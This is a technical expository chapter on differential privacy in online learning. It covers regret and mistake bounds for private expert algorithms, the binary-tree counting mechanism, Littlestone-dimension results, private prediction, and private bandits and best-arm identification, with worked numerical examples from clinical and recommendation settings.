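The convergence rates above apply to a model trained once on a fixed dataset. In each round, an online learner makes a prediction, sees the right answer and updates its model before the next case arrives. A clinic learns online if it predicts at discharge whether each patient will be readmitted and updates its model as it learns the outcomes. Researchers score an online learner by its regret over T rounds, which is the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best fixed rule in its class. If some rule in the class is always right, the regret equals the number of mistakes, and the mistake bound is the highest expected number on any such sequence of cases.

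Each updated model is a new output, and a record from round 10 influences the models of all later rounds, so the DP guarantee has to cover the whole sequence. In this section the privacy unit is one event, the data of a single round. Under pure DP, a patient who appears in ten rounds therefore has a weaker guarantee, with ten times the stated epsilon.

Online learning theory assumes that an adversary picks the hardest cases, instead of treating them as a random sample. An oblivious adversary fixes the whole sequence before the first round, knowing the algorithm but not its random draws. An adaptive adversary picks each case after seeing the outputs so far. Real data can be adaptive with or without malice. Shoppers react to the recommendations they see, and fraudsters change tactics when a bank blocks them. Without privacy, both adversaries force the same regret up to constants, but under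 DP the type of adversary can determine whether learning is possible at all.

### Running totals and the tree mechanism

Many online algorithms need only running totals, such as the number of readmissions so far or the total loss of each candidate model. Suppose one yes/no event arrives in each of T = 2²⁰ (about a million) rounds, and the data holder publishes the count so far after every round, with a total epsilon of 1.

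The simplest method adds separate Laplace noise to each total. There are 2²⁰ totals, so each gets an epsilon of 1/2²⁰, and the noise on each has a standard deviation of about 1.5 million, which is more than the largest possible count. Another method adds noise once to each event, at epsilon 1, and sums the noisy events. Each event enters the data only once, so epsilon does not have to be split, but the last total contains a million noise terms, which together have a standard deviation of about 1,450.

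Two groups of researchers independently introduced the binary-tree mechanism in 2010. It stores noisy counts for blocks of rounds. With eight rounds, the blocks are the eight single rounds, the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, the halves 1–4 and 5–8, and the full block 1–8. The mechanism estimates the total after round 7 by adding the noisy counts for 1–4, 5–6 and 7. Any running total uses at most one block of each size, and each event belongs to exactly one block of each size.

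With 2²⁰ rounds there are 21 block sizes, so one event affects 21 counts. Each count gets an epsilon of 1/21, which gives it noise with a standard deviation of about 30. A running total adds at most 20 blocks, so its noise has a standard deviation of at most 30 · √20, or about 130.

| Method | Noise after about a million rounds (2²⁰) | Noise after about a billion rounds (2³⁰) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate noise on every total | 1.5 million | 1.5 billion |
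| Noise on every event | 1,450 | 46,000 |
| Binary tree | 130 | 240 |

*Standard deviation at a total event-level epsilon of 1, for the noisiest total.*

An error of 130 is negligible in a count of 100,000. The error is proportionally larger in early totals, because the mechanism sets its noise for the full length of the stream. The standard deviation is already about 51 after 100 rounds.

The noise on a single total grows as (log T)^1.5/ε, and the largest error over all T totals grows as (log T)²/ε. For sixteen years the best lower bound under pure DP was only log T/ε, so a much better mechanism might have existed. *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen, 2026) proved that every pure-DP mechanism has a largest error of at least order (log T)²/ε, even if it sees the whole stream in advance. *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially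 Private Continual Counting* (Harrison and Leeman, 2026) proved matching bounds for approximate DP. When δ is at most 1/T, as practitioners recommend, the growth rate is the same as under pure DP.

The constants in these results could be improved. Replacing Laplace noise with Gaussian noise in the tree lowers the standard deviation from about 133 to about 117 when δ is 10⁻⁷, but raises it to about 153 when δ is 10⁻¹².

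### Choosing among experts

In online prediction from experts, an algorithm picks one of N experts in each round and then sees every expert's loss, a number between 0 and 1. An expert can be any fixed source of predictions, such as one of ten readmission models.

The standard non-private method is multiplicative weights, which picks each expert with probability proportional to exp(−η · the expert's loss so far), where η is a learning rate. With N experts and T rounds, its regret is at most ln N/η + ηT, and the best η gives a regret of order √(T log N). The picks are already random, and one round changes each expert's total loss by at most 1, so each pick satisfies pure DP with an epsilon of 2η. With ten experts and 2²⁰ rounds, the best η is about 0.0015, and advanced composition gives a total epsilon of about 26 at a δ of 10⁻⁷. Reducing the total epsilon to 1 requires an η about 18 times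 smaller, which raises the regret bound from about 3,100 to about 28,000.

Agarwal and Singh (2017), in *The Price of Differential Privacy for Online Learning*, avoid paying for each pick. They run the tree mechanism on the experts' losses and choose only from the noisy totals, so the choices are post-processing. Their algorithm picks the mix of experts that minimises the noisy total loss plus a penalty that discourages abrupt changes. Its regret is of order

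√(T log N) + N · log N · (log T)²/ε

The privacy term is separate from √T because, when losses are linear, the expected regret depends on the distribution of the noise in each round but not on how the noise in one round relates to the noise in another. We can therefore analyze the algorithm as if it drew its noise once, before the first round, and reused it in every round. The noise then acts like a single error in the starting totals. This argument requires every total to carry the same amount of noise, so Agarwal and Singh add extra draws to totals that use few blocks.

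They describe privacy as "free" once epsilon is at least about 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. For 2²⁰ rounds, that is about 0.001. This threshold ignores the logarithms and the number of experts, N. With ten experts and 2²⁰ rounds, leaving out constants, the statistical term is about 1,550 and the privacy term is about 4,400/ε, so the two are equal when epsilon is about 2.8. With 2³⁰ rounds, they are equal when epsilon is about 0.2.

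The same method works for online linear optimisation, in which each choice is a point in a region of N-dimensional space and the loss is a weighted sum of the point's coordinates. For example, a choice might divide an advertising budget among N channels. Agarwal and Singh obtain a regret of order √T + N(log T)²/ε when the region is a ball and √(NT) + N(log T)²/ε when it is a cube. The previous bound for the cube was √(NT)/ε, which guarantees nothing until T exceeds N/ε². With N = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the previous bound becomes informative after 100,000 rounds and the newer one after about 10,000, ignoring logarithms. If the algorithm receives only the loss of its own choice, the privacy term in Agarwal and Singh's bound multiplies √T instead of adding to it.

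### Changing experts less often

The factor N in the privacy term makes the tree a poor choice for thousands of experts. *Private Online Prediction from Experts* (Asi, Feldman and colleagues, 2022) reduces this factor to log N by using a lazy version of multiplicative weights. The probabilities barely change between rounds, so the algorithm can usually keep its current expert and draw a new one only occasionally, while each expert's overall chance of being used in any round remains the same as if the algorithm drew every time. With fewer draws, each can use more of the privacy budget. A switch could still reveal that the current expert has just done badly, so the algorithm also makes some switches at random.

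Against an oblivious adversary, this gives regret of order √(T log N) + T^(1/3) · log N/ε. *Private Online Learning via Lazy Algorithms* (Asi, Koren and colleagues, 2024) improved the dependence on epsilon to 1/ε^(2/3), partly by grouping rounds into batches. With many experts, the smallest epsilon at which privacy does not worsen the regret rate fell from about T^(−1/6) to T^(−1/4), or from 0.1 to 0.03 for 2²⁰ rounds.

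A regret of √T is still a weak guarantee when one expert is nearly perfect. If the best expert loses only 32 in 2²⁰ rounds, a regret of √T means losing about 1,000 more. Li and Ye (2026), in *Private Online Prediction from Experts with Small Losses*, gave the first private algorithm whose regret scales with √L*, where L* is the best expert's total loss. The algorithm considers switching experts only after a noisy test shows that the current one has lost a certain amount, so the number of switches depends on how much the experts lose rather than on the number of rounds. When L* is small, there are few switches, and the algorithm can use a higher learning rate.

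The problem is easier still when losses are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Suppose the best expert's average loss is lower than every other's by at least Δ. The algorithm in *Optimal Gap-Dependent Regret for Private Stochastic Decision-Theoretic Online Learning* (Cesari and Colomboni, 2026) divides time into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, keeps one expert throughout each block, and chooses that expert privately from the losses in the previous block. Each event influences only one choice, so every choice can use the full epsilon. The regret is at most 1,000 · (log N/Δ + log N/ε), however many rounds follow, and no pure-DP algorithm has a better rate. The log N/Δ term comes from telling the best expert from close rivals, and the log N/ε term comes from privately ruling out the clearly bad ones. The privacy term is the larger of the two only when epsilon is smaller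 than Δ.

| Losses | Guarantee | Without privacy | With privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, few experts | pure | √(T log N) | √(T log N) + N log N (log T)²/ε |
| Fixed in advance, many experts | approximate | √(T log N) | √(T log N) + T^(1/3) log N/ε^(2/3) |
| Fixed in advance, best expert loses L* | pure | √(L* log N) + log N | about √(L*/ε) + 1/ε, times logarithms |
| Independent draws, gap Δ | pure | log N/Δ | log N/Δ + log N/ε |

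*Regret with full feedback, constants and some logarithmic factors left out.*

Adaptive adversaries are much harder to beat when there are many experts. Asi, Feldman and colleagues proved that with at least 2T experts and an epsilon of at most 0.1, an adaptive adversary forces any pure-DP algorithm to have regret proportional to T, so its average regret per round does not shrink. In their construction, choosing a good expert reveals one fact about the private records, and the adversary then makes that expert bad. The algorithm can keep its losses low only by revealing many such facts, which is not possible under DP. Li and Ye proved that under approximate DP the adversary can still force regret of about √T/(ε log T), even when one expert never errs. Without privacy, regret in that case is only of order log N.

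### Littlestone dimension

A readmission model usually comes from a class with far too many rules to treat each as an expert. For such classes, the number of mistakes depends on the Littlestone dimension, which Nick Littlestone introduced in 1988. For a class of yes/no rules, this is the largest number of questions an opponent can ask, each depending on the answers so far, such that every possible sequence of answers agrees with some rule in the class.

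Suppose a patient has a risk score from 1 to 7, and each rule predicts readmission for scores at or above some cut-off from 1 to 8. An opponent first asks about a score of 4. If the answer is yes, the cut-offs 1 to 4 remain, and if it is no, 5 to 8 remain. The next question, about a score of 2 or 6, leaves two cut-offs, and a third leaves one. The opponent can contradict the learner's prediction each time, so the Littlestone dimension is 3. Doubling the number of cut-offs adds one to the dimension. If scores can be any real number, the opponent can keep halving the range of cut-offs forever, and the dimension is infinite.

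A large class can have a small dimension. *On the Growth of Mistakes in Differentially Private Online Learning* (Dmitriev, Szabó and Sanyal, 2024) uses point functions, which are rules that label exactly one item "yes" and all others "no". A learner that predicts "no" until its first mistake makes only one, because that mistake reveals the special item and therefore the rule. The dimension is 1 however many items there are.

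Littlestone gave an algorithm whose number of mistakes never exceeds the dimension. For each new case, it compares the rules that would remain if the answer were yes with those that would remain if it were no, and predicts the answer whose remaining rules have the higher dimension. Each wrong prediction lowers the dimension of the remaining rules by at least one. The bound does not depend on T, and no deterministic algorithm can improve on it.

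### Private learning and online learning

The Littlestone dimension also determines which classes a private algorithm can learn from a fixed dataset. A class is learnable if, for any desired accuracy, some finite number of records is enough, whatever population they come from. Ramponi and Sanyal (2022) recount the two proofs behind this connection in *Do you pay for Privacy in Online learning?*. Noga Alon, Roi Livni, Maryanthe Malliaris and Shay Moran showed in 2019 that a class learnable under approximate DP must have a finite Littlestone dimension, and Mark Bun, Livni and Moran proved the converse in 2020. So approximate-DP algorithms can learn exactly the classes that a non-private online learner can learn with a bounded number of mistakes.

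Cut-off rules on the real line therefore have no private learner, although they are among the easiest classes to learn without privacy. A non-private learner can place its cut-off anywhere between the highest score labelled no and the lowest labelled yes. An accurate private learner must also become more likely to predict yes somewhere between low and high scores. The 2019 proof uses a large set of scores on which the private learner's behaviour depends only on the order of the records. On that set, the learner's chance of predicting yes must jump noticeably at one of the records.

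Moving that record moves the jump. Any two positions of the record give neighbouring datasets, so their outputs must have nearly the same distribution. Yet someone who saw enough outputs could find the jump by binary search. Under DP, only finitely many positions can be distinguished this way for a given number of records, but an infinite domain has infinitely many. A larger epsilon raises the limit, but it stays finite as long as δ is small.

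In practice, a data holder can avoid this result by rounding scores. The 2019 lower bound on the number of records grows with log* of the Littlestone dimension. The log* of a number is how many times one must take the logarithm to bring it down to 1 or less. Scores stored with 64 bits give a dimension of about 64, and log* of 64 is 4. Under pure DP, the required number of records grows in proportion to the dimension itself, so the corresponding term is about 64.

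### Mistakes that grow with log T

The equivalence concerns private learning from a fixed dataset. Ramponi and Sanyal asked whether a private online learner can also eventually stop making mistakes. For every private algorithm known at the time, the number of mistakes grew at least as fast as log T, where T is the number of rounds.

Li, Wang and Ye (2025), in *The Limits of Differential Privacy in Online Learning*, first posted in 2024, proved that a private learner's mistakes must grow with the number of rounds, T, for every class except those with a single rule or with two rules that disagree on every case. If δ is at most ε/T and ε is not extremely small, any private online learner makes at least a constant times log T/ε mistakes on some sequence, even against an oblivious adversary. For classes of higher Littlestone dimension, the bound is the dimension times log T/ε.

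The proof uses two rules that agree on one case, the dummy, and disagree on another, the informative case. The learner can't tell from the dummy's label which rule is right. On a stream of dummies, the learner must still publish a model every round, and each model contains a prediction for the informative case. If these predictions follow the first rule at least half the time, the adversary makes the second rule the true one and inserts the informative case wherever the learner is still likely to get it wrong.

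The adversary inserts the informative case whenever the chance of a mistake is at least one third. Each insertion adds at least one third to the expected number of mistakes, so a learner with few expected mistakes faces at most some small number k of insertions. After them, its models mostly give the right answer on the informative case. The adversary builds m streams, where m is roughly T/k, by starting the insertions at a different time in each. Each stream differs from the dummy stream in at most k rounds, and an observer can tell from the published models, at least roughly, when the insertions began.

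This is a packing argument, because it packs many distinguishable results close to one dataset. Let Oᵢ be the event that the outputs point to starting time i, and let p be the probability of Oᵢ on stream i. Changing k rounds changes any probability by at most a factor of e^(kε) under pure DP, so on the dummy stream each Oᵢ has a probability of at least p · e^(−kε). These events exclude one another, which means that their probabilities add up to at most 1:

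m · p · e^(−kε) ≤ 1, and therefore k ≥ ln(m · p)/ε

If the starting time could be identified from the outputs with certainty, a million streams would require k to be at least 14 at epsilon 1 and 138 at epsilon 0.1. In practice, it can be identified less reliably. Li and colleagues search for it by halving the range of possible times, using random choices and a fixed number of runs of the learner. Their success rate falls as m grows, but slowly enough that ln(m · p) remains proportional to log T.

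The two classes are exceptions because no dummy exists for them. When two rules disagree on every case, every round provides evidence for one of them, and the evidence soon outweighs the noise.

Log T grows slowly. It doubles when the number of rounds rises from a thousand to a million, while the average number of mistakes per round falls by a factor of almost 500. The result also concerns the hardest sequence, and Li and colleagues left open whether a private learner must make this many mistakes when the cases are drawn at random from a fixed population.

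The argument requires a small δ and weakens as δ grows. An algorithm that uses each record with probability δ, without protecting it, makes only about 1/δ mistakes per unit of Littlestone dimension. Sanyal (2026), in *Private online learning and prediction for Littlestone classes*, proved a lower bound for nearly the whole range of δ. For every class of dimension 2 or more, the bound is the dimension times the smaller of (log T)^(2/3)/ε and 1/δ, provided that δ is at most ε² and T is large enough. The number of mistakes therefore still grows with T even when δ is 1/log T, which is about 7% for a million rounds.

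### How close algorithms come to the lower bound

In 2021 Noah Golowich and Roi Livni gave the first private online learner for every class of finite Littlestone dimension. Over T rounds, it makes order log T mistakes against an oblivious adversary and order √T against an adaptive one. *Private Online Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Li, Wang and Ye, 2025) lowers the adaptive bound to order log T. The mistake bounds for both algorithms include a factor that is doubly exponential in the dimension. If the unknown constant in the exponent were 1, that factor would be 16 at dimension 2 and about 10¹⁹ at dimension 6.

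*Private Learning of Littlestone Classes, Revisited* (2025) replaces the doubly exponential factor with a polynomial one for oblivious adversaries. Sanyal gives the mistake bound as the Littlestone dimension to the power 9.5, times log T · log(1/δ)/ε. The lower bound is proportional to the dimension, so a large gap remains.

Privacy changes the rate much less when no rule in the class is always right, because regret then grows as √T even without privacy, much faster than a logarithm. For oblivious adversaries and a fixed class, the 2025 adaptive-adversary paper gives a regret bound of order √(T log T) + T^(1/3)/ε^(2/3). This matches the regret of the best known constructive non-private algorithm when ε is at least about T^(−1/4).

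### Pure and approximate DP against adaptive adversaries

Point functions also show that the choice between pure and approximate DP can matter more than the size of epsilon. A pure-DP learner can learn them against an oblivious adversary, even over infinitely many items. In *The Limits of Differential Privacy in Online Learning*, Li and colleagues proved that against an adaptive adversary, any pure-DP learner for point functions on N items must make at least on the order of min((log N)/ε, T) mistakes over T rounds. With infinitely many items, it errs on a constant fraction of rounds. Approximate DP keeps the number of mistakes at order log T.

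The proof is again a packing argument, with one stream for each possible special item. In about half the rounds, the adversary shows an item other than the special one, labelled no, and favours items that recent models labelled yes. Without these rounds, a learner could avoid mistakes by labelling everything yes, and its models would reveal nothing about which item is special. With them, a learner that makes few mistakes must label the special item yes and almost everything else no, so its models identify one item out of N. Any two streams differ in at most T rounds, so by the packing inequality this is possible only if T is at least of order log N/ε.

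Under approximate DP, changing k rounds can multiply a probability by up to e^(kε) and add a multiple of δ. The packing argument relies on probabilities of order 1/N, which the guarantee no longer constrains once they fall below δ. An algorithm can therefore publish counts for infinitely many possible items, each accurate to within 8 · ln(8/δ)/ε, by reporting zero for every item that never occurred.

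Pure differential privacy is still workable for a finite catalogue. With N = 2⁶⁴ items and ε = 0.1, (log N)/ε is about 444, which is a small number of mistakes over a million rounds.

### Releasing answers instead of models

All the learners above publish a complete model every round. A data holder can instead keep the model secret and release only its answers. In 2018, Cynthia Dwork and Vitaly Feldman studied this approach, called private prediction, for a single question. A standard method splits the records into groups, trains an ordinary model on each and takes a noisy vote, so one record can change only one vote. If 150 of 200 models predict yes, a vote with epsilon 0.1 returns yes more than 99% of the time.

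The number of records needed to make a single private prediction depends on the VC dimension rather than the Littlestone dimension, which limits private learning. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that the rules in a class can label in every possible way. Cut-off rules have a VC dimension of 1 even on the real line, so private prediction works for them there, although private learning is impossible.

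The drawback is that every answer uses some of the privacy budget, which doesn't happen with a model trained under DP. A thousand votes at an epsilon of 0.1 each have a total epsilon of 100 under basic composition, or about 26 under advanced composition at a delta of 10⁻⁵.

*Private Everlasting Prediction* (2023) shows how to answer an unlimited number of questions with a fixed privacy budget. The predictor has to keep changing its rule, because answers from an unchanging rule would in effect publish it, and the predictor would then face the same limits as a private learner. It also has to learn from the questions, because a predictor that relies only on its original training records needs as many of them as a private learner does. The privacy guarantee therefore covers the questions too. In this construction, the number of training records needed grows roughly with the square of the VC dimension.

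Private everlasting prediction assumes that questions come from the same population as the training records, and a few from outside it can make later answers inaccurate. *Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction* (2024) protects against this and relaxes the privacy definition so that the number of training records need not grow with the number of questions.

Online learners also benefit from keeping their models secret. Sanyal considers a predictor that sees a case, releases a yes or no, and then learns the right answer. The guarantee, joint DP, limits what all the other answers reveal about a person's data, but does not cover the answer to that person's own case. For every class of finite Littlestone dimension, Sanyal gives a predictor whose expected number of mistakes does not depend on T. An online learner that publishes its models reveals how it would label the informative case in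 every round, even when only dummies arrive. A predictor that releases only answers can change its rule during those rounds without revealing the change, because the old and new rules give the same answer to a dummy.

Sanyal's bound is proportional to log²(2/(εδ))/ε², so it stays constant as the number of rounds T grows only if δ is fixed. The usual advice is to keep δ below 1/T, which means lowering δ as T grows, and the bound then grows at least as fast as (log T)². That is faster than the log T growth for learners that publish their models, whose predictions also satisfy joint DP. With 2²⁰ rounds, an ε of 1 and a δ of 10⁻⁷, the logarithmic factor is about 280 for Sanyal's predictor and about 30 for the learner that handles adaptive adversaries. Sanyal's bound also grows doubly exponentially with the Littlestone dimension. Haim Kaplan and colleagues published an earlier predictor in 2023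 whose bound grows only with the square of the dimension, but that bound increases with (log T)² even at a fixed δ.

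## Private bandits and reinforcement learning

The expert algorithms above learn after each round how every option would have done, but a doctor who prescribes one medicine learns only how that medicine worked. Researchers call choosing repeatedly with this limited feedback the multi-armed bandit problem, after a slot machine with several levers. In each of T rounds, an algorithm picks one of K arms and receives a random reward from that arm alone, so it must use some rounds to check arms that look worse. William Thompson introduced the problem in 1933 while considering clinical trials that shift patients towards whichever medicine seems to work better.

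Azize, Wu and colleagues (2025) start from such a trial in *Optimal Regret of Bernoulli Bandits under Global Differential Privacy*. The doctor keeps the outcomes secret and publishes only which medicine each patient received, but each choice depends on earlier outcomes. Suppose medicines A and B have each cured 11 of 20 patients, and the next patient always gets the one with the higher cure rate, or A if they are tied. Patient 41 gets A. If it works, A's rate rises to 57% and patient 42 gets A too. If it fails, A's rate falls to 52%, below B's 55%, and patient 42 gets B. Anyone who knows the rule and the earlier outcomes can work out patient 41's outcome from patient 42's medicine.

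A private bandit algorithm makes the whole published sequence of choices satisfy DP. The privacy unit is one patient's outcome, and the guarantee is pure DP in the central model unless stated otherwise. An arm's gap Δ is how far its cure rate falls below the best arm's. Regret is the expected number of cures lost. To calculate it, multiply each arm's gap by the expected number of patients who received that arm, then add the results.

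### From tree noise to phases

A rough calculation estimates the regret. Telling an inferior arm from the best one, with a chance of error around 1/T, takes on the order of log T/Δ² patients. Giving each of them the inferior arm loses Δ cures on average, so the regret is about log T/Δ. Adding Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to the arm's count of cures changes its measured cure rate after n patients by at most about log T/(nε). This error falls below Δ once n reaches log T/(εΔ), and giving that many patients the inferior arm loses log T/ε cures. The total regret is of order log T/min(Δ, ε) for each inferior arm.

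Mishra and Thakurta published DP-UCB, the first private algorithm with logarithmic regret, in 2015. It is a private version of UCB, which computes the highest cure rate each arm could plausibly have and picks the arm where that rate is highest. DP-UCB updates the totals after every patient with the tree mechanism, and its regret from privacy grows as (log T)^2.5/ε per arm. *Differentially Private Contextual Linear Bandits* (Shariff and Sheffet, 2018) proved that any private algorithm must incur regret of order K log T/ε. DP-UCB's bound is larger than this by a factor of (log T)^1.5, which is about 51 for a million patients.

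Sajed and Sheffet removed that factor in 2019 with DP-SE, a private form of successive elimination. In each phase, DP-SE gives every remaining medicine to equally many patients, computes noisy cure rates, and drops the medicines that are clearly worse. It then discards the earlier outcomes and starts a longer phase. Each outcome affects only one noisy cure rate, so the algorithm can use the full epsilon for every rate, and the number of phases grows only as log T. *When Privacy Meets Partial Information* (Azize and Basu, 2022) applies the same approach to UCB. Each medicine has its own phases, and the algorithm uses only the outcomes from that medicine's latest completed phase. Its regret is of the same order as in the rough calculation, the sum of log T/min(Δ, ε) over the inferior medicines.

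Azize and Basu also considered the hardest cure rates for a given T. The regret is then at least of order √(KT) or K/ε, whichever is larger. The two are equal when epsilon is about √(K/T), or 0.002 for five medicines and a million patients. This agrees with the formula for known gaps, because the hardest gap for a non-private algorithm is also about √(K/T).

### An exact price for each arm

For arms with yes/no rewards, known as Bernoulli arms, Azize, Wu and colleagues found the constant in front of log T as well. Let μ* be the best cure rate and μₐ the rate of an inferior arm. Take any private algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than every power of T, whatever the cure rates. As T grows, its regret divided by log T is at least the sum over inferior arms of

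(μ* − μₐ) / d_ε(μₐ, μ*)

where

d_ε(μₐ, μ*) = min over z between μₐ and μ* of [ ε · (z − μₐ) + kl(z, μ*) ]

and

kl(z, y) = z · log(z/y) + (1 − z) · log((1 − z)/(1 − y))

The last quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how quickly outcomes with a true rate of z build up evidence against a rate of y. The difference z − μₐ is the total variation distance between two yes/no outcomes with rates z and μₐ. So d_ε splits the interval from μₐ to μ* into two parts, one measured by a privacy term and the other by a statistical term, with the dividing point set to make the total as small as possible.

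The proof compares the real trial with an imaginary one in which the inferior arm's cure rate is slightly above μ*. Suppose n patients receive that arm. Raising its cure rate from μₐ to z turns about n(z − μₐ) failures into cures. Under DP, changing that many records alters the probability of any sequence of choices by a factor of at most e^(εn(z − μₐ)). Raising the rate from z to just above μ* alters it by another factor of about e^(n · kl(z, μ*)). The product of these two factors, minimized over z, is e^(n · d_ε).

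In the imaginary trial the arm is the best one, so a good algorithm gives it to n or fewer patients with probability only about 1/T. In the real trial that probability is at most e^(n · d_ε)/T, which is close to zero unless n reaches about (log T)/d_ε. The algorithm must therefore give the inferior arm to at least about that many patients.

Two algorithms, DP-KLUCB and DP-IMED, can get arbitrarily close to this bound. They divide each arm's data into phases that grow by a fixed ratio, such as 2 or 1.1, and add one draw of Laplace noise to each phase's total. Unlike earlier algorithms, they keep the noisy totals from old phases and add them all together. With doubling phases, a million patients fill about 20 phases, and the combined noise has a standard deviation of about 6.3/ε. At an epsilon of 0.25, that is about 25 cures, which is negligible in a count of hundreds of thousands.

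The leading term of the regret is at most the lower bound times the growth ratio. A ratio near 1 means more phases and more noise, but the extra regret grows more slowly than log T. The result also refuted a 2021 conjecture that an optimal private bandit algorithm has to discard old rewards.

### Close arms tolerate a smaller epsilon

Setting the derivative of the bracket in d_ε to zero gives the best dividing point. It is the rate whose log-odds, log(z/(1 − z)), are lower than those of μ* by exactly epsilon. If that rate is at or below μₐ, the minimum is at z = μₐ and the stretch priced by privacy has length zero. This happens when

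ε ≥ log(μ*/μₐ) + log((1 − μₐ)/(1 − μ*))

Above this threshold, d_ε equals the ordinary KL divergence and the private lower bound is the same as the non-private one. Privacy then does not increase the leading term of the regret, although noise can still add regret that grows more slowly than log T. The table gives the leading term of the lower bound for two medicines and a million patients.

| Cure rates | Threshold | No privacy | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
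|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.50 | 0.04 | 691 | 691 | 691 | 1,579 |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.41 | 68 | 68 | 157 | 1,398 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 15 | 139 | 1,382 |

*Expected cures lost, calculated from the formula for d_ε with T = 1,000,000.*

Nearly equal medicines have the lowest threshold because even a non-private trial must test them on many patients. With cure rates of 0.51 and 0.50, about 69,000 patients must receive the inferior medicine without privacy. At an epsilon of 0.1, Laplace noise has a standard deviation of 14 cures, which shifts a cure rate based on 69,000 patients by around 0.0002, far less than the gap of 0.01. With cure rates of 0.9 and 0.1, about eight patients would be enough without privacy. The same noise is larger than that number of patients, so the private trial must give the inferior medicine to about 174 people.

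Well below the threshold, the loss is close to log T/ε per inferior arm whatever the gap, so the last column is almost constant. The easy trial has the largest relative increase, a factor of 22 at an epsilon of 0.1, but that is only 133 extra lost cures among a million patients.

With more than two arms, each inferior arm has its own threshold. Azize, Wu and colleagues ran simulations with five arms, a million rounds and several epsilons. In one, the best arm had a rate of 0.75 and the others 0.7, which puts the threshold at 0.251, almost equal to the epsilon of 0.25 they used. In another, the inferior arms had rates from 0.625 down to 0.25 and thresholds from 0.59 to 2.2, so all of them were in the high-privacy regime. The two new algorithms had lower regret than three earlier private ones in every setting, by a factor of up to ten.

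### When patients randomise their own outcomes

No such threshold exists in the local model, where the algorithm has no access to the true outcomes. Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann (2017) studied this model in *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy*, motivated by online advertising. In their setting, each user applies randomised response to a click before sending it.

Randomised response pulls all average rewards towards one half and shrinks every gap by a factor of (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). The number of rounds needed to tell two arms apart grows with the inverse square of the gap, so the regret bound is multiplied by

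( (e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1) )²

This is about 4.7 at epsilon 1 and 400 at epsilon 0.1. For cure rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the leading term over a million patients at epsilon 0.1 is about 27,700 lost cures, compared with 157 in the central model. For rates of 0.51 and 0.50, where central privacy adds no lost cures at the same epsilon, about 28 million patients would have to receive the worse medicine before the noisy reports revealed that it was worse, so a trial of a million patients could not identify the better one.

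### Trials that stop when they have an answer

Many trials aim to identify the best treatment with as few patients as possible, rather than to cure as many participants as they can. This problem is called best-arm identification. *Differentially Private Best-Arm Identification* (Azize, Jourdan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dose-finding trial with three to ten dose levels. The doctor has to tell health authorities which dose each patient received and which dose is recommended. The doses given, the recommended dose and the trial's stopping time all depend on earlier patients' reactions, so the privacy guarantee must cover all three.

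Jourdan and Azize (2025), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification under Differential Privacy*, showed that d_ε also governs this problem. If the trial may recommend a wrong dose with probability at most r, the expected number of patients is at least a characteristic time multiplied by log(1/(3r)). For small epsilon, the characteristic time approaches

(1/ε) · Σ 1/Δₐ

where the sum includes the best dose, with the smallest gap standing in for its own. Suppose one of five doses works for 60% of patients and the others for 50%. With a 5% risk of error, the trial then needs at least about 9,500 patients at an epsilon of 0.01. Without privacy, the same bound is roughly 850.

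Their algorithm repeatedly tests the current leader against its closest challenger. As the permitted risk of error shrinks, it needs fewer than eight times the minimum number of patients at every epsilon. This is a much looser match than the one for regret. In the local model, the number of patients grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Azize, Jourdan and colleagues give a local algorithm that needs a number of patients within a factor of four of the minimum when both epsilon and the permitted risk are small.

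### Decisions that must suit the person

So far, the best arm has been the same for everyone. But a recommender or a doctor usually has information about the current person, called the context, and the best choice depends on it. Regret is then measured against the best policy, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each context.

If the context is private and DP covers every action, no algorithm can learn a policy that depends on the context well. For example, suppose there are two types of patient, and each responds to a different medicine. Under pure DP, changing a patient's type can change the probability of receiving a given medicine by at most a factor of e^ε. An algorithm that treats both types equally well therefore chooses correctly with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1). This is 73% at epsilon 1 and 52.5% at epsilon 0.1, which is only slightly better than ignoring the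 context. The mistakes continue at the same rate even after the algorithm has learned which medicine suits each type, so regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, as Shariff and Sheffet proved.

Shariff and Sheffet therefore turned to joint DP, which exempts a person's own answer from the guarantee. Changing one person's context and reward can change the probabilities of the actions everyone else receives by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. A shopper still sees products that match their search, but later shoppers could learn little about that search even if they all pooled their recommendations.

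Algorithms usually meet this guarantee with a method called a billboard. The system maintains noisy statistics that satisfy ordinary DP and so could be displayed publicly, and it computes each person's action from those statistics and that person's own data. A change in one person's data then affects other people's actions only through the noisy statistics.

Joint DP does not protect a person's data from an observer who sees the action chosen for that person. *Randomized algorithms for precise measurement of differentially-private, personalized recommendations* (2023) rejects joint DP because a third party, such as the platform, sees each recommendation in its setting. The same problem arises in a trial that publishes every patient's treatment. If doctors choose treatments based on medical history, a published treatment reveals something about that patient's history, and joint DP does not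 limit how much.

### An impossibility result for online allocation

Yang, Mushsharat and colleagues (2026) worked out these limits in *Online Allocation with Differential Privacy* for systems that share a fixed budget among people who arrive one at a time. One example is a battery-powered server that chooses which AI model answers each request. A large model gives better answers but drains the battery faster. The budget leaks information, since a user who suddenly gets a small model can infer that earlier requests used a lot of energy.

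They measure performance by the competitive ratio, the reward the algorithm collects divided by the most anyone could have collected knowing all requests in advance. They proved that under ordinary DP, regret is always proportional to T, and the ratio an algorithm can guarantee over long sequences is at most δ, or zero under pure DP.

A short calculation shows where δ comes from. Suppose that there are M possible actions, that only one of them earns a reward for a given user, and that the user's private context determines which. Let pᵢ be the probability of choosing action i for a user who needs it, and qᵢ the probability of choosing it for some fixed other user. DP requires

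pᵢ ≤ e^ε · qᵢ + δ

The qᵢ add up to at most 1, so the average of the pᵢ is at most e^ε/M + δ. With M = 1,000 actions, an epsilon of 1 and a negligible δ, the algorithm finds the right action for fewer than 0.3% of users on average. As M grows, the bound approaches δ. More data cannot help, because the constraint applies to the current user's own context and not to what the system has learned from others.

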